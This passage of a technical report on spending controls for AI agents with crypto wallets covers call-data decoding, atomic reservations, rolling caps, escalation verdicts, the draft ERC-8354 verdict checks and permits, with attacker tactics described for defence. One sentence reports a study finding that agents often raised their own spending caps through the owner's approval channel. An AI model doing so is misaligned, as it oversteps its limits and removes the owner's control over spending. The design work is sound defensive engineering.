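Suppose the owner's ether is in a contract with a function called `withdraw(uint256)`, where `uint256` means that the function takes one whole number. To withdraw 0.05 ETH, the agent sends the contract 36 bytes of call data. The first four bytes identify the function, and the other 32 hold the amount in wei, 50,000,000,000,000,000. As in the earlier withdrawal from a contract, the transaction's value field is zero.

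A rule that checks only the value field would therefore pass a withdrawal of 500 ETH. ERC-8354 describes an action with separate fields for the value and the call data, so a policy has to check both.

The call to `withdraw(uint256)` has no recipient argument, so a recipient rule has no address in the call data to compare. Contracts with this function usually pay the caller. In some investment contracts, the number passed to the function is a count of shares, and each share may be worth more than one ether. So for each allowed contract and method, the decision point needs a record of which argument holds the amount, what unit it is in and who gets the money. It should not infer the meaning of any other call.

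In Wang's design, the signing component decodes the transaction it is about to sign and applies the policy to the recipient, token and amount it finds there, ignoring any figures the agent supplied. It does not sign a bare hash, because nobody can recover an amount from one. A request it cannot decode goes to the owner. PolicyLayer's service never receives the signed transaction. It relies on software on the customer's side to describe the payment accurately.

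Mistakes in units are harder to notice. USDC has six decimal places, so 100 USDC appears in call data as 100,000,000. A checker that assumed ether's eighteen places would read this as 0.0000000001 USDC, and no realistic payment would reach the cap. Wang keeps a separate limit for each token on each blockchain, in that token's smallest unit, and refuses automatic approval where the owner has set no limit. Separate limits need no price feed, but they don't cap the total across tokens. An owner who allows 100 a day in each of two dollar tokens has allowed about $200 a day.

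The checker must also reject amounts that make no sense, such as negative ones. One version of *Concordat* (2026), a framework in which agents can hand work and budget to other agents, accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed over minus 50 would have increased its own allowance by 50. The next version fixed this. Ethereum's `uint256` type rules out negative numbers, but software that tracks a budget off the blockchain often allows them.

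### Two payments at the same moment

Suppose the owner caps the agent at 100 USDC a day and the agent has spent 80. Two of its tasks each request 15 USDC at the same time. For request A, the decision point looks up the total spent, calculates 80 + 15 = 95, and allows the payment. It looks up the total for request B before A is recorded, so it gets 95 again and allows that payment too. The agent has now spent 110 USDC. An attacker who controls the agent can do this deliberately, with many more than two requests.

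The remedy is to check the total and add the new amount to it in one step that no other request can interrupt. Programmers call such a step atomic, and the amount it sets aside is a reservation. Request A now raises the total to 95. When the decision point checks request B, the total would come to 110, so it refuses the request.

A running total of completed payments cannot keep overlapping requests within a budget. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for online services, states that accepted requests never exceed the daily budget. But it calculates the day's spending from settled payments or used approvals, so a request that is approved but not yet completed would not count. As described, the guarantee holds only if each request finishes before the next is approved. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, separates checking from reserving. A preliminary check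 rejects a request that would exceed the limit but sets nothing aside, while a reservation records the maximum the action could use before it starts.

A contract that holds the funds largely avoids the problem. The blockchain executes transactions one after another, and if a transaction fails partway, the blockchain undoes all its changes, including any to the spending counter.

Off the blockchain, every copy of the decision point must share one up-to-date total. Saha rules out any arrangement in which two servers could reserve the same money. Schrock (2026) points out in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token alone cannot enforce a shared budget. If two servers each receive a copy of a signed grant for 100 USDC, both could find the signature valid and allow the full 100.

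Several caps may apply to one payment, so Saha requires the decision point to check all the budgets before reserving money from any of them. Otherwise, a payment that fits the hourly cap but exceeds the daily one could use up part of the hourly allowance even though it is never sent.

If a payment fails, the decision point should release its reservation, but only once the payment can no longer happen. Wang's design counts the money as spent once a signature leaves the signing component, and releases it only if signing does not complete. This cautious rule will leave some budget unused, but it is right for an ordinary Ethereum transaction because the agent could still broadcast the signed transaction days later. Releasing the reservation is safer when a transaction has failed in a final block, since it has used up its counter number and cannot run again.

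Saha points out that a caller could exhaust a budget by collecting permissions and never reporting what happened to them. He proposes a deadline, after which the permission is void and the decision point records its expiry and returns the held money to the budget. For a wallet, this works only if the signing service has not yet signed, because a deadline in the policy system does not cancel a signature.

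When the outcome is unclear, *Agent libOS* charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement. The same approach suits costs that are unknown in advance. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning budgets for language-model use, proposes reserving an upper estimate before each call and refunding the unused part afterwards. A wallet can treat the network fee this way because the transaction sets a maximum fee.

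### Caps that reset and payments that split

A cap of 100 USDC a day needs a definition of "day". If the counter resets at midnight, the agent can spend 100 USDC at 23:58 and another 100 at 00:02 without breaking the rule.

A rolling window fixes this by adding up the payments of the past 24 hours instead of those since midnight. The agent could not spend anything at 00:02 and would have to wait until 23:58 the next evening. Cobo uses rolling windows for all its limits. Wang uses them for the daily and weekly limits but resets the monthly limit with the calendar, so an agent could spend heavily just before and just after the month changes, as far as the weekly limit allows. An allowance that refills at fixed times, like the one in Safe's module, has the same weakness as the midnight reset. But it is cheaper for a contract to run, because the contract stores one running total instead of a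 dated list of payments.

Even a rolling cap lets the agent spend the whole day's money in a few seconds. Wang warns that when a policy also restricts payments to certain hours, an attacker can queue requests to do this as soon as those hours begin. An hourly cap below the daily one gives the owner some time to notice.

Splitting also gets around approval thresholds. Suppose a different owner has no daily cap but must approve any payment above 500 USDC. An attacker who wants 540 USDC has the agent make six payments of 90, and the owner is never asked to approve any of them.

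The threshold should therefore apply to a running total as well as to each payment. If the rule adds up what the agent has paid each recipient over the past week, the first five payments, 450 USDC in all, still go through to the attacker. The sixth would take the total to 540, so the decision point holds it for the owner. An attacker could get around a per-recipient total by using six different addresses, so the owner also needs a total for all recipients together or a list of approved addresses.

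Risks other than overspending can also build up across purchases. The consultancy Thoughtworks points out that ten permitted purchases can leave a company dependent on one supplier, or give sensitive data to several services. It suggests extra checks for new suppliers, long contracts and unusual changes in buying patterns. A spending engine can detect a new supplier fairly easily, but to detect a lengthening commitment it would need contract records, which many companies have never put into a form that software can use.

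Owners cannot solve all this by approving every action, which Thoughtworks says would remove the reason for having an agent. Saha summarises his protocol as never running an irreversible action without a person, which would mean the owner had to approve every blockchain payment. His detailed rules appear looser, because they let some actions run automatically within a budget and do not explicitly require those actions to be reversible. For a wallet, letting the agent make small irreversible payments without approval, within a tight total limit, seems a reasonable risk.

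### Allow, deny, escalate, and failure to evaluate

Besides "allow" and "deny", a policy check needs a third answer, "escalate", which holds the payment until a person decides. aioc's *RFC-0004* (2026), a design document for agent software, explains that if the check also returns "deny" for payments that need approval, the records no longer distinguish a refusal from a request for approval, and the application cannot build a consistent approval process on them.

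Wang's engine either approves a payment or sends it to the owner. It never refuses one outright, even at fifty times the cap. Saha forbids sending such payments to the owner, saying that nobody should have to consider a payment whose details already break the policy. Saha's approach seems better for a firm limit. The owner can still write a softer rule that requires approval for payments between, say, 0.1 and 0.5 ETH and refuses anything larger.

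ERC-8354 has no option to escalate, but it distinguishes more types of refusal. Each verdict includes a decision (allow or deny) and one of four kinds. Comments in the code on Ethereum's standards site link a denial by rule to a list of forbidden items, and an absence of authorisation to a list of allowed items. The next steps in this table are suggestions for a wallet, not part of the standard.

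| Kind of verdict | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 0.05 ETH to a listed supplier | Continue to signing |
| Denied by a rule | The recipient is on a list of known thieves | Refuse, and warn the owner if it happens again |
| Authorised by no rule | The recipient is on no list | Refuse, or ask the owner |
| Could not be evaluated | The policy store is offline | Stop, repair the fault and check again |

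*ERC-8354* adds the kinds because a payment that a rule forbids needs different handling from one that no rule permits. A new supplier often won't be on any list, and the owner may want to add it, but asking the owner to reconsider a known thief wastes time and risks a mistake. In all four cases, only a verdict of "allow" can release a payment, and a contract must reject any verdict whose decision and kind don't match.

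A failed evaluation must stop the payment, just as a signer should refuse to sign when the verdict service is down. If the cap is in dollars and the price service fails, the checker cannot determine whether the agent is asking for $50 or $50,000 worth of a token. An attacker could also cause a failure by sending call data that the checker cannot decode.

The wallet should still record the failure separately from an ordinary refusal. Saha also separates the caller's errors from the decision point's own. A garbled request gets a denial marked "malformed". If the decision point has lost its rules or budget records, it should not present this as a routine denial, because somebody has to repair it. Wang sends undecodable requests to the owner, which also stops them temporarily, but an owner shown a string of bytes has little basis for approving the request.

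### Who may change a rule or approve an exception

Changing a rule and approving an exception are different powers. If the agent needs to pay a supplier 0.3 ETH once, the owner can approve that payment and leave the 0.1 ETH cap unchanged. Raising the cap to 0.3 ETH would also permit every later payment of that size, and owners forget to lower caps.

Saha requires that approval for an exception cover one action, work only once and have a deadline. The decision point records who gave the approval and when, then checks the payment again before releasing it. If the owner has activated an emergency stop since approving the payment, it still fails. In Wang's system, approved payments also count towards the budget, so repeated exceptions cannot add up untracked.

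Wang matches the approval required for a lasting change to its danger. Raising a spending limit, widening the agent's general authority or clearing the recipient list requires a fingerprint or face scan on the owner's phone. Adding a recipient, removing the restriction on hours, lowering the minimum balance, switching off first-payment review or extending a policy's expiry needs only an explicit confirmation. Adding a recipient arguably belongs in the stricter group, because an attacker who gets one new address onto the list can collect the full daily cap every day without changing any limit.

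The power to change a rule should belong to whoever set it. Owners change their own settings, as with Coinbase's controls, which are behind a login separate from the agent. Changing a mandate requires a new signature. If a third party keeps the rules, that party changes them, and the owner may be unable to grant an exception. Some systems keep applying an old rule for a time after it is replaced.

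The agent may request a change to the rules but must not be able to make one with its own credentials. Saha requires separate credentials for requesting verdicts and for administration, which includes approving payments and reloading the policy. Wang's signing component accepts a change or an approval only if it is signed with the owner's key on the owner's device. This protection fails if the agent or an attacker gains control of that device.

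The owner may also stop reading approval requests if there are too many. Wang describes an attacker who triggers 50 requests in half an hour hoping for this, and says that his system does not yet limit the rate. Refusing requests that have no chance of succeeding, without asking the owner, would remove many of them. Limiting how many approvals can be pending would also help, though a flood of requests could then delay a legitimate one.

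*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), the Cornell Tech and Yale study mentioned earlier, found that agents often raised their own spending caps when they could access the channel the owner used to approve changes. The agent must therefore have no access to that channel.

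## Tying a verdict to one transaction

A payment can go wrong even after the owner approves it in person, because there is always a gap between the check and the transfer. The gap may last a few milliseconds inside a signing service, or an hour if the agent waits for network fees to fall. If somebody changes the payment in that time, a verdict on 0.05 ETH could release 5 ETH. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The verdict is also only data, so anyone who sees it can copy it, reuse it or present it as their own.

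ERC-8354, the draft standard for secret policies, has to handle all of this because the operator's engine issues a verdict in one place and a contract uses it in another. Fatonie and colleagues wrote the draft in July 2026. According to its discussion thread, Ethereum's editors have since merged it into the official repository, but that only publishes the text. Its status is still "Draft", and it cannot become final until two unfinished standards it depends on are final. In early August, nobody had audited the accompanying code. An early version had seven checks and the current one has nine, so a builder should note which version a library follows.

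### The action commitment

The draft computes the action commitment from seven values:

```
commitment = keccak256( chain, policy domain, agent, target,
                        value, keccak256(call data), action number )
```

`keccak256` is Ethereum's usual hash function. The policy domain is the operator that keeps the rules, and the action number counts the agent's actions.

Suppose the owner's ether sits in a vault, a contract with the `withdraw(uint256)` function described earlier. A second contract, the spending contract, calls the vault once a verdict has passed. The target is the vault's address. The value is zero because Ethereum defines value as only the ether sent with the call, and the 0.05 ETH appears only in the call data.

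| Part of the commitment | In the example | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1, Ethereum's main network | Get a withdrawal approved on a test network, then make it with real money |
| Policy domain | The owner's chosen operator | Take a verdict from an operator with loose rules to a contract that should follow strict ones |
| Agent | Number 42 | Use a payment approved for an agent with higher limits |
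| Target | The vault | Make the same call to another vault, or redirect a plain payment |
| Value | 0 | Raise a plain payment from 0.05 to 5 ETH |
| Hash of the call data | `withdraw`, 0.05 ETH | Withdraw 500 ETH, or call a different function |
| Action number | 7 | Repeat the withdrawal under the same approval |

Without the action number, two identical withdrawals would have the same commitment, so the contract could not distinguish a copy of the first payment from a second payment that the operator had separately approved.

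The policy engine and the spending contract must compute the same hash, so they have to arrange the seven values in the same way. One contributor to the discussion tested this on a 0.05 ETH `withdraw(uint256)` call on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. The hash computed by hand matched the one from the draft's code.

### The other fields of the verdict

A verdict has nine fields. Two of them repeat the agent and the policy domain in readable form, because nobody can recover them from a hash and the checking contract has to look them up. These are the other seven:

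| Field | What it holds | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action commitment | The hash of the seven values | Use a verdict on 0.05 ETH to release any payment |
| Policy root | A hash that identifies the registered rules | Go on using verdicts issued under rules the operator has replaced |
| Executor | The one address allowed to use the verdict | Copy somebody's verdict in transit and use it first |
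| Expiry | A time, in seconds | Save up verdicts and use them months later |
| Nullifier | A value that marks the verdict as used | Collect the same payment repeatedly |
| Decision | 1 for allow, 0 for deny | Pass off a genuine verdict of refusal as a permission |
| Kind | One of the four kinds of answer | Present a firm refusal as a technical fault and ask the owner to override it |

The executor field matters because a transaction normally waits in a public queue before it enters a block. Anyone can read a verdict there and try to use it first, which is called front-running.

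The engine attaches a zero-knowledge proof to the verdict. All nine fields are public inputs to the proof, so changing any field invalidates it.

The draft also requires the proving program to calculate the nullifier from the domain, agent, commitment and action number. If the operator could choose the nullifier, it could issue several for one action, each allowing one payment. The same concern came up in the discussion of ERC-8380, a related proposal in which the issuer keeps a private counter that makes each permission unique. An issuer that advances the counter twice for one human approval creates two valid permissions, and the contract cannot detect that both came from the same approval. A counter on the blockchain is easier to audit than a private one.

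### Nine checks on a 0.05 ETH withdrawal

Suppose the engine issues the verdict at 12:00, with an expiry of 13:00 and the agent's own address as executor. At 12:05 the agent signs the verdict and sends it to the spending contract with the proof and the call details.

The spending contract first computes the commitment itself. It uses the call it is about to make, the ID of the chain it runs on and its own count of agent 42's actions, which stands at 7. The result matches the commitment in the verdict, so the contract raises its count to 8 and passes the verdict, proof and signature to the guard. The guard is the contract that checks verdicts, through a function called `consume`. It runs these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

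1. The decision and the kind agree. Here they are "allow" and "allowed".
2. The agent exists. Agent 42 must appear in the domain's identity registry, if the domain has named one; otherwise the guard skips this check.
3. The policy domain is active.
4. The decision is "allow".
5. The caller is the executor or has the executor's signature. The caller here is the spending contract, so the guard looks for the agent's signature on this verdict and finds it.
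6. The verdict has not expired. It is 12:05, and the expiry is 13:00.
7. Nobody has used the nullifier before.
8. The policy root is current, or the operator replaced it only recently.
9. The proof is valid for this domain's program and for all nine fields as they stand.

The guard then records the nullifier as used. The spending contract calls the vault, which pays out 0.05 ETH. If the vault's call fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the changes to the count and the nullifier, and the agent can try again with the same verdict. Both records change before any money moves, so a malicious receiving contract cannot call back midway and use the verdict twice.

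The order of the checks affects only which error message is returned. The checks for malformed verdicts and unknown agents run first because otherwise another failure, such as an inactive domain, could be reported instead.

Ethereum's copy of the guard has a second function, `verify`, which only reports whether a verdict looks valid. It skips check 5 and does not mark the verdict as used. A developer who called `verify` instead of `consume` would lose the protection against copying. They would also lose the protection against reuse, unless the spending contract kept its own record of used verdicts.

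### Four changes to the withdrawal

If an attacker changes the amount in the call data from 0.05 ETH to 5 ETH, the spending contract computes a commitment that doesn't match the one in the verdict and rejects the transaction before the nine checks begin. If the attacker also writes the new commitment into the verdict, the commitments match, but check 5 fails because the agent signed the original verdict. An attacker who controls the agent could have it sign the altered verdict and pass check 5, but check 9 would then fail because the engine's proof belongs to the original verdict.

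The same call fails if it is sent again. The spending contract's count is now 8, but the verdict was for action 7, so the commitments differ. Even if the contract kept no count, check 7 would refuse the call because the nullifier has already been used.

**Another chain.** A spending contract on another chain includes that chain's ID in its calculation, so it gets a different commitment. The nine checks alone are weaker here, because the nullifier is still unused on the second chain and the guard cannot read the chain ID inside a hash. Check 5 would catch a copied signature, because the agent's signature also covers the chain and the guard's address. But an executor that calls the guard directly needs no signature. In that case, if the domain is active on both chains with the same rules, only the spending contract's calculation stops the reuse.

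A chain ID protects the money only if the software carrying out the action checks that the ID matches the chain it is running on. According to Turnkey, a company that signs transactions for other businesses, the trading platform Hyperliquid does not make this check. The sender chooses the chain ID in a Hyperliquid message, and a different field determines whether the message applies to the live or the test system.

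**Another address.** A stranger who copies the verdict and the proof, but has no signature from the agent, fails check 5.

### Copying the signature too

In this arrangement, the agent's signature is in the same public transaction as the verdict, so a stranger can copy them. Ethereum's interface file describes this as neutral, on the grounds that any submitter causes the same action. That is true if the stranger goes through the spending contract. The withdrawal then happens as approved, and the stranger pays the network fee.

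But the stranger can also call the guard directly. The guard would mark the verdict as used without moving any money, and the agent's own transaction would then fail check 7. Nothing is stolen, but the withdrawal is stuck. Asking for a new verdict on the same withdrawal doesn't help, because the failed transaction left the count at 7 and the same details produce the same nullifier. The agent would have to change a detail, such as withdrawing one wei less, or complete a different action first. The stranger could then block the new attempt by paying another fee.

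The commitment also leaves out the account that pays. If two departments have separate spending contracts under the same operator and guard, somebody could submit a verdict meant for the first department's contract through the second's, and the second department would pay. This works only if both contracts have the same count for that agent, which is most likely for an agent's first payment, when both counts are zero.

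Naming the spending contract as the executor solves both problems. A stranger can no longer use up the verdict at the guard, and another department's contract fails check 5. Ethereum's example spending contract supports this arrangement, but anyone can call that contract, so a stranger could still choose when an approved payment goes out. A real wallet should also accept calls only from its own agent.

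### When the spending contract skips the comparison

The guard's `consume` function receives the verdict and the proof but not the action, so all nine checks can pass regardless of what the spending contract is about to do.

Suppose the developer of the spending contract forgets to make it recompute the commitment. The agent obtains a genuine verdict on a 0.05 ETH withdrawal and submits it with call data for 500 ETH. The decision is "allow", the executor is correct, the nullifier is fresh and the proof is valid, so the guard accepts the verdict and the vault pays out 500 ETH. The guard logs this as a proper use of a valid verdict. To find the discrepancy, somebody would have to recompute the commitment from the transaction on the ledger and compare it with the logged one.

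The draft's own tests show how little the guard knows. In the first test, the commitment is the hash of the word "action", which describes no payment at all, and the guard accepts the verdict. (The tests use a stand-in that approves any proof, but a real proof would not tell the guard what the spending contract does next.)

Fatonie and colleagues saw this problem early. One of them called leaving the comparison to each developer a "footgun" and proposed passing the action itself to `consume`. The published version instead keeps the guard small and supplies shared code for computing the hash. This was reasonable for a component that many contracts will share, but the draft says that the guard must recompute the commitment, which the published guard cannot do. A developer who installs that guard could easily assume that it meets the requirement and omit the comparison.

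The contract must compute the commitment from the call it will actually make. If it instead accepts a hash from the caller and compares it with the one in the verdict, an attacker can supply both and they will match. A contributor to the discussion of *ERC-8301*, a proposed standard for agents' workflows, describes fixing a similar flaw in a system that reviews transactions. The system used to accept a description of what to check, but now it takes a transaction's hash and looks up the contract and the events itself.

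The example spending contract makes this comparison correctly and uses its own policy domain in the calculation, but it never checks that the verdict names the same domain. The guard looks up the proof checker for the domain named in the verdict. A hostile operator with a domain in the same registry could therefore register a proof checker that accepts everything, put its own domain in the verdict, and fill in the correct commitment for a 500 ETH withdrawal. Every check would pass. The risk depends on who may register a domain, but one added line that rejects verdicts from any domain other than the contract's own would remove it.

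A builder can test for both mistakes by submitting a valid verdict with a different amount, target or chain, and then submitting a verdict from a different domain. Every attempt should fail.

### Expiry and replaced rules

The verdict from 12:00 expires at 13:00. At 12:10 the operator replaces its rules, perhaps because a supplier has turned out to be a fraud. The draft lets each domain set a grace period during which verdicts under the old rules still work, and this operator has chosen 30 minutes. The verdict therefore works until 12:40:

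```
last use = the earlier of  expiry                        (13:00)
                           replacement + grace period    (12:10 + 0:30 = 12:40)
```

If the operator had replaced the rules at 12:45, the grace period would have run to 13:15 and the verdict would have expired first, at 13:00. Both limits are exclusive, so a transaction stamped exactly 12:40:00 is too late. The block's timestamp determines whether a transaction is on time, so an agent that submits at 12:39 and waits two minutes for a block misses the deadline.

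A second replacement at 12:20 does not change the 12:40 limit, because each set of rules has its own grace period, which starts when the operator replaces that set. Ethereum's registry code stores the eight most recently replaced sets. If an operator replaces more than eight sets within one grace period, the oldest is dropped early, which blocks some good payments but lets no bad ones through.

The verdict does not include the time the engine issued it. An engine that still had the old rules at 12:30 could issue a new verdict under them, and the guard would accept it for another ten minutes.

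The grace period exists because the spending contracts may be on several chains, and rule changes take time to reach each one. According to Fatonie and colleagues, having no grace period makes verdicts unusable whenever the copies are out of sync, while a long one lets a withdrawn rule keep authorising payments. They suggest that an operator facing hostile agents keep it shorter than the time between blocks on the slowest chain, which for Ethereum itself would be about 12 seconds. Delays in passing on a change can also keep an old verdict valid for longer. If another chain's registry receives the 12:10 change at 12:15 and starts the grace period then, the old verdict works there until 12:45.

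Choosing the expiry involves a similar trade-off. If the policy engine goes offline for 40 minutes, the agent can't get new verdicts, but with a one-hour expiry it can keep using the ones it already has. A five-minute expiry would leave it stuck for most of the outage. The longer expiry only helps with payments the agent already knows about, because each verdict covers one exact action. With the example contract, the agent must also make those payments in order. If it holds verdicts for actions 7, 8 and 9 and the first expires unused, it can't use the other two until it completes some other action as number 7.

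A long expiry is most dangerous when something other than a rule changes. If the owner learns at 12:15 that the invoice behind a payment was forged, the rules haven't changed, so the verdict stays valid until 13:00. The draft has no function for cancelling a single verdict. For small routine payments, an expiry of a few minutes seems better, since a delayed payment usually costs less than a wrong one.

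### The emergency shutdown

An operator that cannot wait for the grace period can revoke its whole policy domain. If it does so at 12:12, the verdict fails check 3 from that moment, although it would otherwise have worked until 12:40. A registry on another chain cannot apply the revocation until it receives it.

Revocation stops every agent and every payment under the domain, including legitimate ones. It may also be permanent. Fatonie and colleagues note that the published registry has no way to reactivate a domain, although the standard does not forbid one. The example spending contract fixes its domain at deployment. Once a developer adds the missing domain check, the contract can move money only with a verdict from that domain, so a permanent revocation would permanently lock any assets the contract holds.

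A real wallet therefore needs another way to move money out, using a key that the owner keeps and the agent cannot access. This key deliberately bypasses the policy, so it deserves at least as much protection as the power to change the rules.

### Signing only what the service checked

A signing service that works outside the blockchain can avoid many of these mechanisms because it produces no separate verdict that someone could steal. It receives the complete unsigned transaction, applies the policy to it, and signs those same bytes without accepting any changes in between.

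Two providers, Turnkey and Coinbase, document rules that apply to the transaction itself, as in Wang's design. In one of Turnkey's examples, the service signs a call to a function named `disperse` only if every recipient in the call is on an approved list. An example in Coinbase's *evm policies* permits signing only if the transaction sends 2 ETH or less.

The signed transaction then provides most of what the draft's fields provide. The signature fixes the chain and every detail of the call, the key determines which account pays, and the account's counter lets the transaction go through only once.

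For this to work, the transaction must be complete before the check. If the service fills in the network fee afterwards, the policy doesn't cover it, and a hijacked agent that can influence the fee could waste a large part of the balance on it. The counter number must also be set before the check. If the service assigns a new one after each check and the agent repeats a request because the first reply was slow, the service would sign two valid transactions and the supplier would be paid twice, for a total of 0.10 ETH. If both requests contain counter number 31, only one of them can go through.

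Fixing every detail in advance is difficult when a person must approve the payment. Fatonie and colleagues discuss such approvals as a possible addition to their standard. If the approval covers the fee and counter, it becomes useless when either changes while the person is deciding. If it leaves them out, the agent can set them to any value. A wallet could reasonably let the person approve a maximum fee, reserve the counter number while they decide, and check the final transaction again before signing.

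If the decision point and the signing service run on separate machines, the service needs a signed verdict from the decision point. The verdict should contain the hash of the unsigned transaction, an expiry time and the name of the signing service that may use it. The service hashes the bytes it has received and signs them only if the result matches the hash in the verdict. It must not rebuild the transaction from a summary, because even a harmless difference in format changes the hash. When the contributor who tested the Sepolia withdrawal retyped a signed record of the review, the encoding of one character changed, and the signature check failed until the contributor submitted the original bytes.

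The verdict's expiry limits only when the service may sign. A signed transaction stays usable after the verdict expires, so the service should sign just before broadcasting. An owner who needs a deadline that still applies after signing has to keep the money in a contract that checks the time.

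## Checking everything a signature allows

Wallets sign both complete transactions and messages that other people turn into transactions later. Some of those messages create rights that outlast the payment. An action commitment can prove that such a message is the one the decision point approved, but not what someone could later do with it.

### A permit for 25 USDC

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. A buyer tells a shopping agent to pay the coffee seller Bean & Byte at most 25 USDC by Friday on Base, a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. The seller's server sends a bill, and the agent asks the wallet to sign a permit.

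A permit is a signed message that creates an allowance, which is a standing right for one address (the spender) to move up to a set amount of somebody else's tokens. Every field of this permit matches the buyer's instructions:

| Field | Value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Spender | Bean & Byte's payout address | Who can draw the money, but not who receives it |
| Value | 25 USDC | The total drawn |
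| Contract and chain | USDC on Base | The token and the network |
| Deadline | Friday | When somebody can submit the permit |

Submitting the permit makes the USDC contract record that the seller may draw 25 USDC, but it doesn't move any money. The record has no expiry date, so the seller can draw the money a year later by calling a function named `transferFrom`. This function takes the recipient's address as an argument, so the seller can send the money to any address.

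If the order falls through and the seller never draws the 25 USDC, a thief who steals the seller's key next spring can still take it. The buyer can revoke the allowance before then, but has no reason to check for one after signing something that appeared to expire on Friday.

You et al. would have the wallet display "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". This slightly overstates the danger, since anyone can submit the permit but only the named spender can spend the allowance. But it is much more accurate than a screen showing the seller's address and Friday's date.

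### Where the order becomes a contract call

The buyer approved a purchase from a shop, and the wallet signed an instruction to a token contract. Google's AP2 deals with the first of these. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these goods. A payment mandate proves to the payment side that the agent may pay for them. (Coverage of the launch, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, describes intent, cart and payment mandates, and some papers still use those names.)

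Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits that the buyer approves in advance, while a closed one covers a single purchase. When the buyer is away, the agent signs the closed mandate with its own key, and whoever verifies it checks the purchase against the limits in the open mandate.

AP2 expresses its limits in the terms of an ordinary purchase. Its *Payment Mandate* identifies the payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, and gives the amount in the currency's smallest unit, so $25 is 2500. An open mandate can restrict the payees, the size of a payment, the total budget, how often the agent pays and the date. No standard field specifies a blockchain, a token contract or a payout address, although AP2 lets designers add properties for new payment methods. The field for the maximum payment takes a whole number of cents, but AP2's own example for it reads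 100.50, so a developer who copied that format could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The x402 protocol starts from the seller's bill. Cloudflare's *x402* and its related documentation describe the sequence:

1. The agent requests something from a web server.
2. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, the token, the network and the merchant's address.
3. The agent gets a payment message signed and repeats the request with the message attached.
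4. The server normally passes the message to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain without holding the money itself.

Google's sample code for AP2 combines it with x402. Its open mandate names merchants and a price range in cents, but the step that signs the payment takes the recipient's address and the amount from the x402 bill, which the merchant's server wrote. Someone therefore has to verify that "Bean & Byte" means this address, that "USD" means this token contract on this chain, and that $25 is 25,000,000 of the token's smallest units. You et al. assign this check to the wallet software that shows the buyer the mandate, which needs registries of merchants and tokens that the merchant can't edit.

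### Authority closure

Once the mandate is translated, the wallet can compare it with everything the signature would permit. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* calls this the signed object's authority closure, defined as every sequence of token transfers out of the signer's account that someone holding the object could cause without another signature from the signer. Under this definition, the holder may control the agent, the merchant, the facilitator and the spender, and may delay, repeat or split payments. The object is acceptable only if the mandate allows every sequence in the closure.

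Nobody can list all those sequences one by one. The group's checker, which they named Closure, instead works out their outer limits from the signed fields and the code of the contract that will act on them. It then applies five tests, and the object must pass them all:

```
chain        =  the mandate's chain
token        =  the mandate's token
recipients   all on the mandate's list of payees
total        ≤  the mandate's cap
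time window  inside the mandate's time window
```

The limits must cover everything an attacker could really do, even if they also cover things an attacker couldn't do. If the checker cannot tell who could receive the money, it has to assume that anyone could.

The buyer's mandate allows the agent to pay Bean & Byte at most 25 USDC, on Base, by Friday. Here are three objects the agent might ask the wallet to sign under that mandate.

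| Signed object | Possible recipients | Largest total | Possible times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer authorisation for 25 USDC, valid until Friday | Bean & Byte | 25 USDC | Until Friday | Accept |
| Permit for 25 USDC, deadline Friday | Anyone | 25 USDC | From signing, with no end | Refuse: recipients, time |
| Delegation of 25 USDC a week to Bean & Byte, for four periods | Bean & Byte | 100 USDC | Four weeks | Refuse: total, time |

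The transfer authorisation follows ERC-3009, a draft standard that USDC supports. The signature covers the payer, the recipient, the amount, a start time, an end time and a single-use number. The token contract checks all of these when the money moves, and pays the named recipient directly.

A delegation is a signed permission for someone else to make a smart account carry out calls. It starts out unlimited, and the signer narrows it with caveats, each of which a small contract enforces. For a caveat that limits spending per period, the checker multiplies:

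```
largest total = amount per period × number of periods the window touches
```

A delegation of 25 USDC a week permits 100 USDC if its four-week window opens at the start of a weekly period. If the window opens mid-period, it overlaps five periods and permits 125 USDC, because a partly covered period still carries the full allowance. A wallet might describe both delegations as "25 USDC a week for four weeks", but an owner who approved 100 USDC for the month should accept only the first.

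An owner needs two caveats to limit who a delegation can pay. The usual one fixes the first argument of the call, but that argument is the same in `transfer(seller, 25)`, which pays the seller, and `approve(seller, 25)`, which gives the seller an allowance to spend anywhere. The owner must therefore also restrict the delegation to `transfer`. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, tells x402 buyers that they can limit a delegation to particular facilitators, amounts and time windows. A limit on facilitators controls who may use the delegation, so a careful buyer also has to limit who gets paid.

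Some objects fail for any mandate that has a list of payees, a cap and an end date, whatever values the agent puts in the fields. These are mainly approvals and permits, which fail because the spender always chooses the recipient. A signed ordinary transfer that the agent keeps for later also fails, because it has no expiry.

The same problem affects signatures for Permit2, a shared contract from the trading platform Uniswap. A user approves Permit2 once for each token, and it then moves that token whenever the user signs a message. The spender named in the message picks the recipient, unless the message includes a "witness", extra signed data that can name the payee. The witness protects the buyer only if the spender is a contract whose code enforces it. x402 payments use a known settlement contract that does, but an impostor contract could accept the same signature and ignore the witness,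 so the checker trusts only contracts on a list.

### Fields, bills and simulations

Most wallets compare fields in some way, but this isn't enough for the permit, because its fields are correct and the problem is what the token contract does with them. Better labels would help a little. If wallets called the deadline "last day to create this allowance", more people would ask how long the allowance lasts.

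An x402 facilitator checks that a payment matches the merchant's bill. This protects the merchant from underpayment, but it doesn't protect the buyer from a dishonest merchant, because the merchant writes the bill. If the bill contains a look-alike address or an amount with too many zeros, a payment with the same details will still match. The facilitator never receives the buyer's mandate, so it can compare the payment only with the bill.

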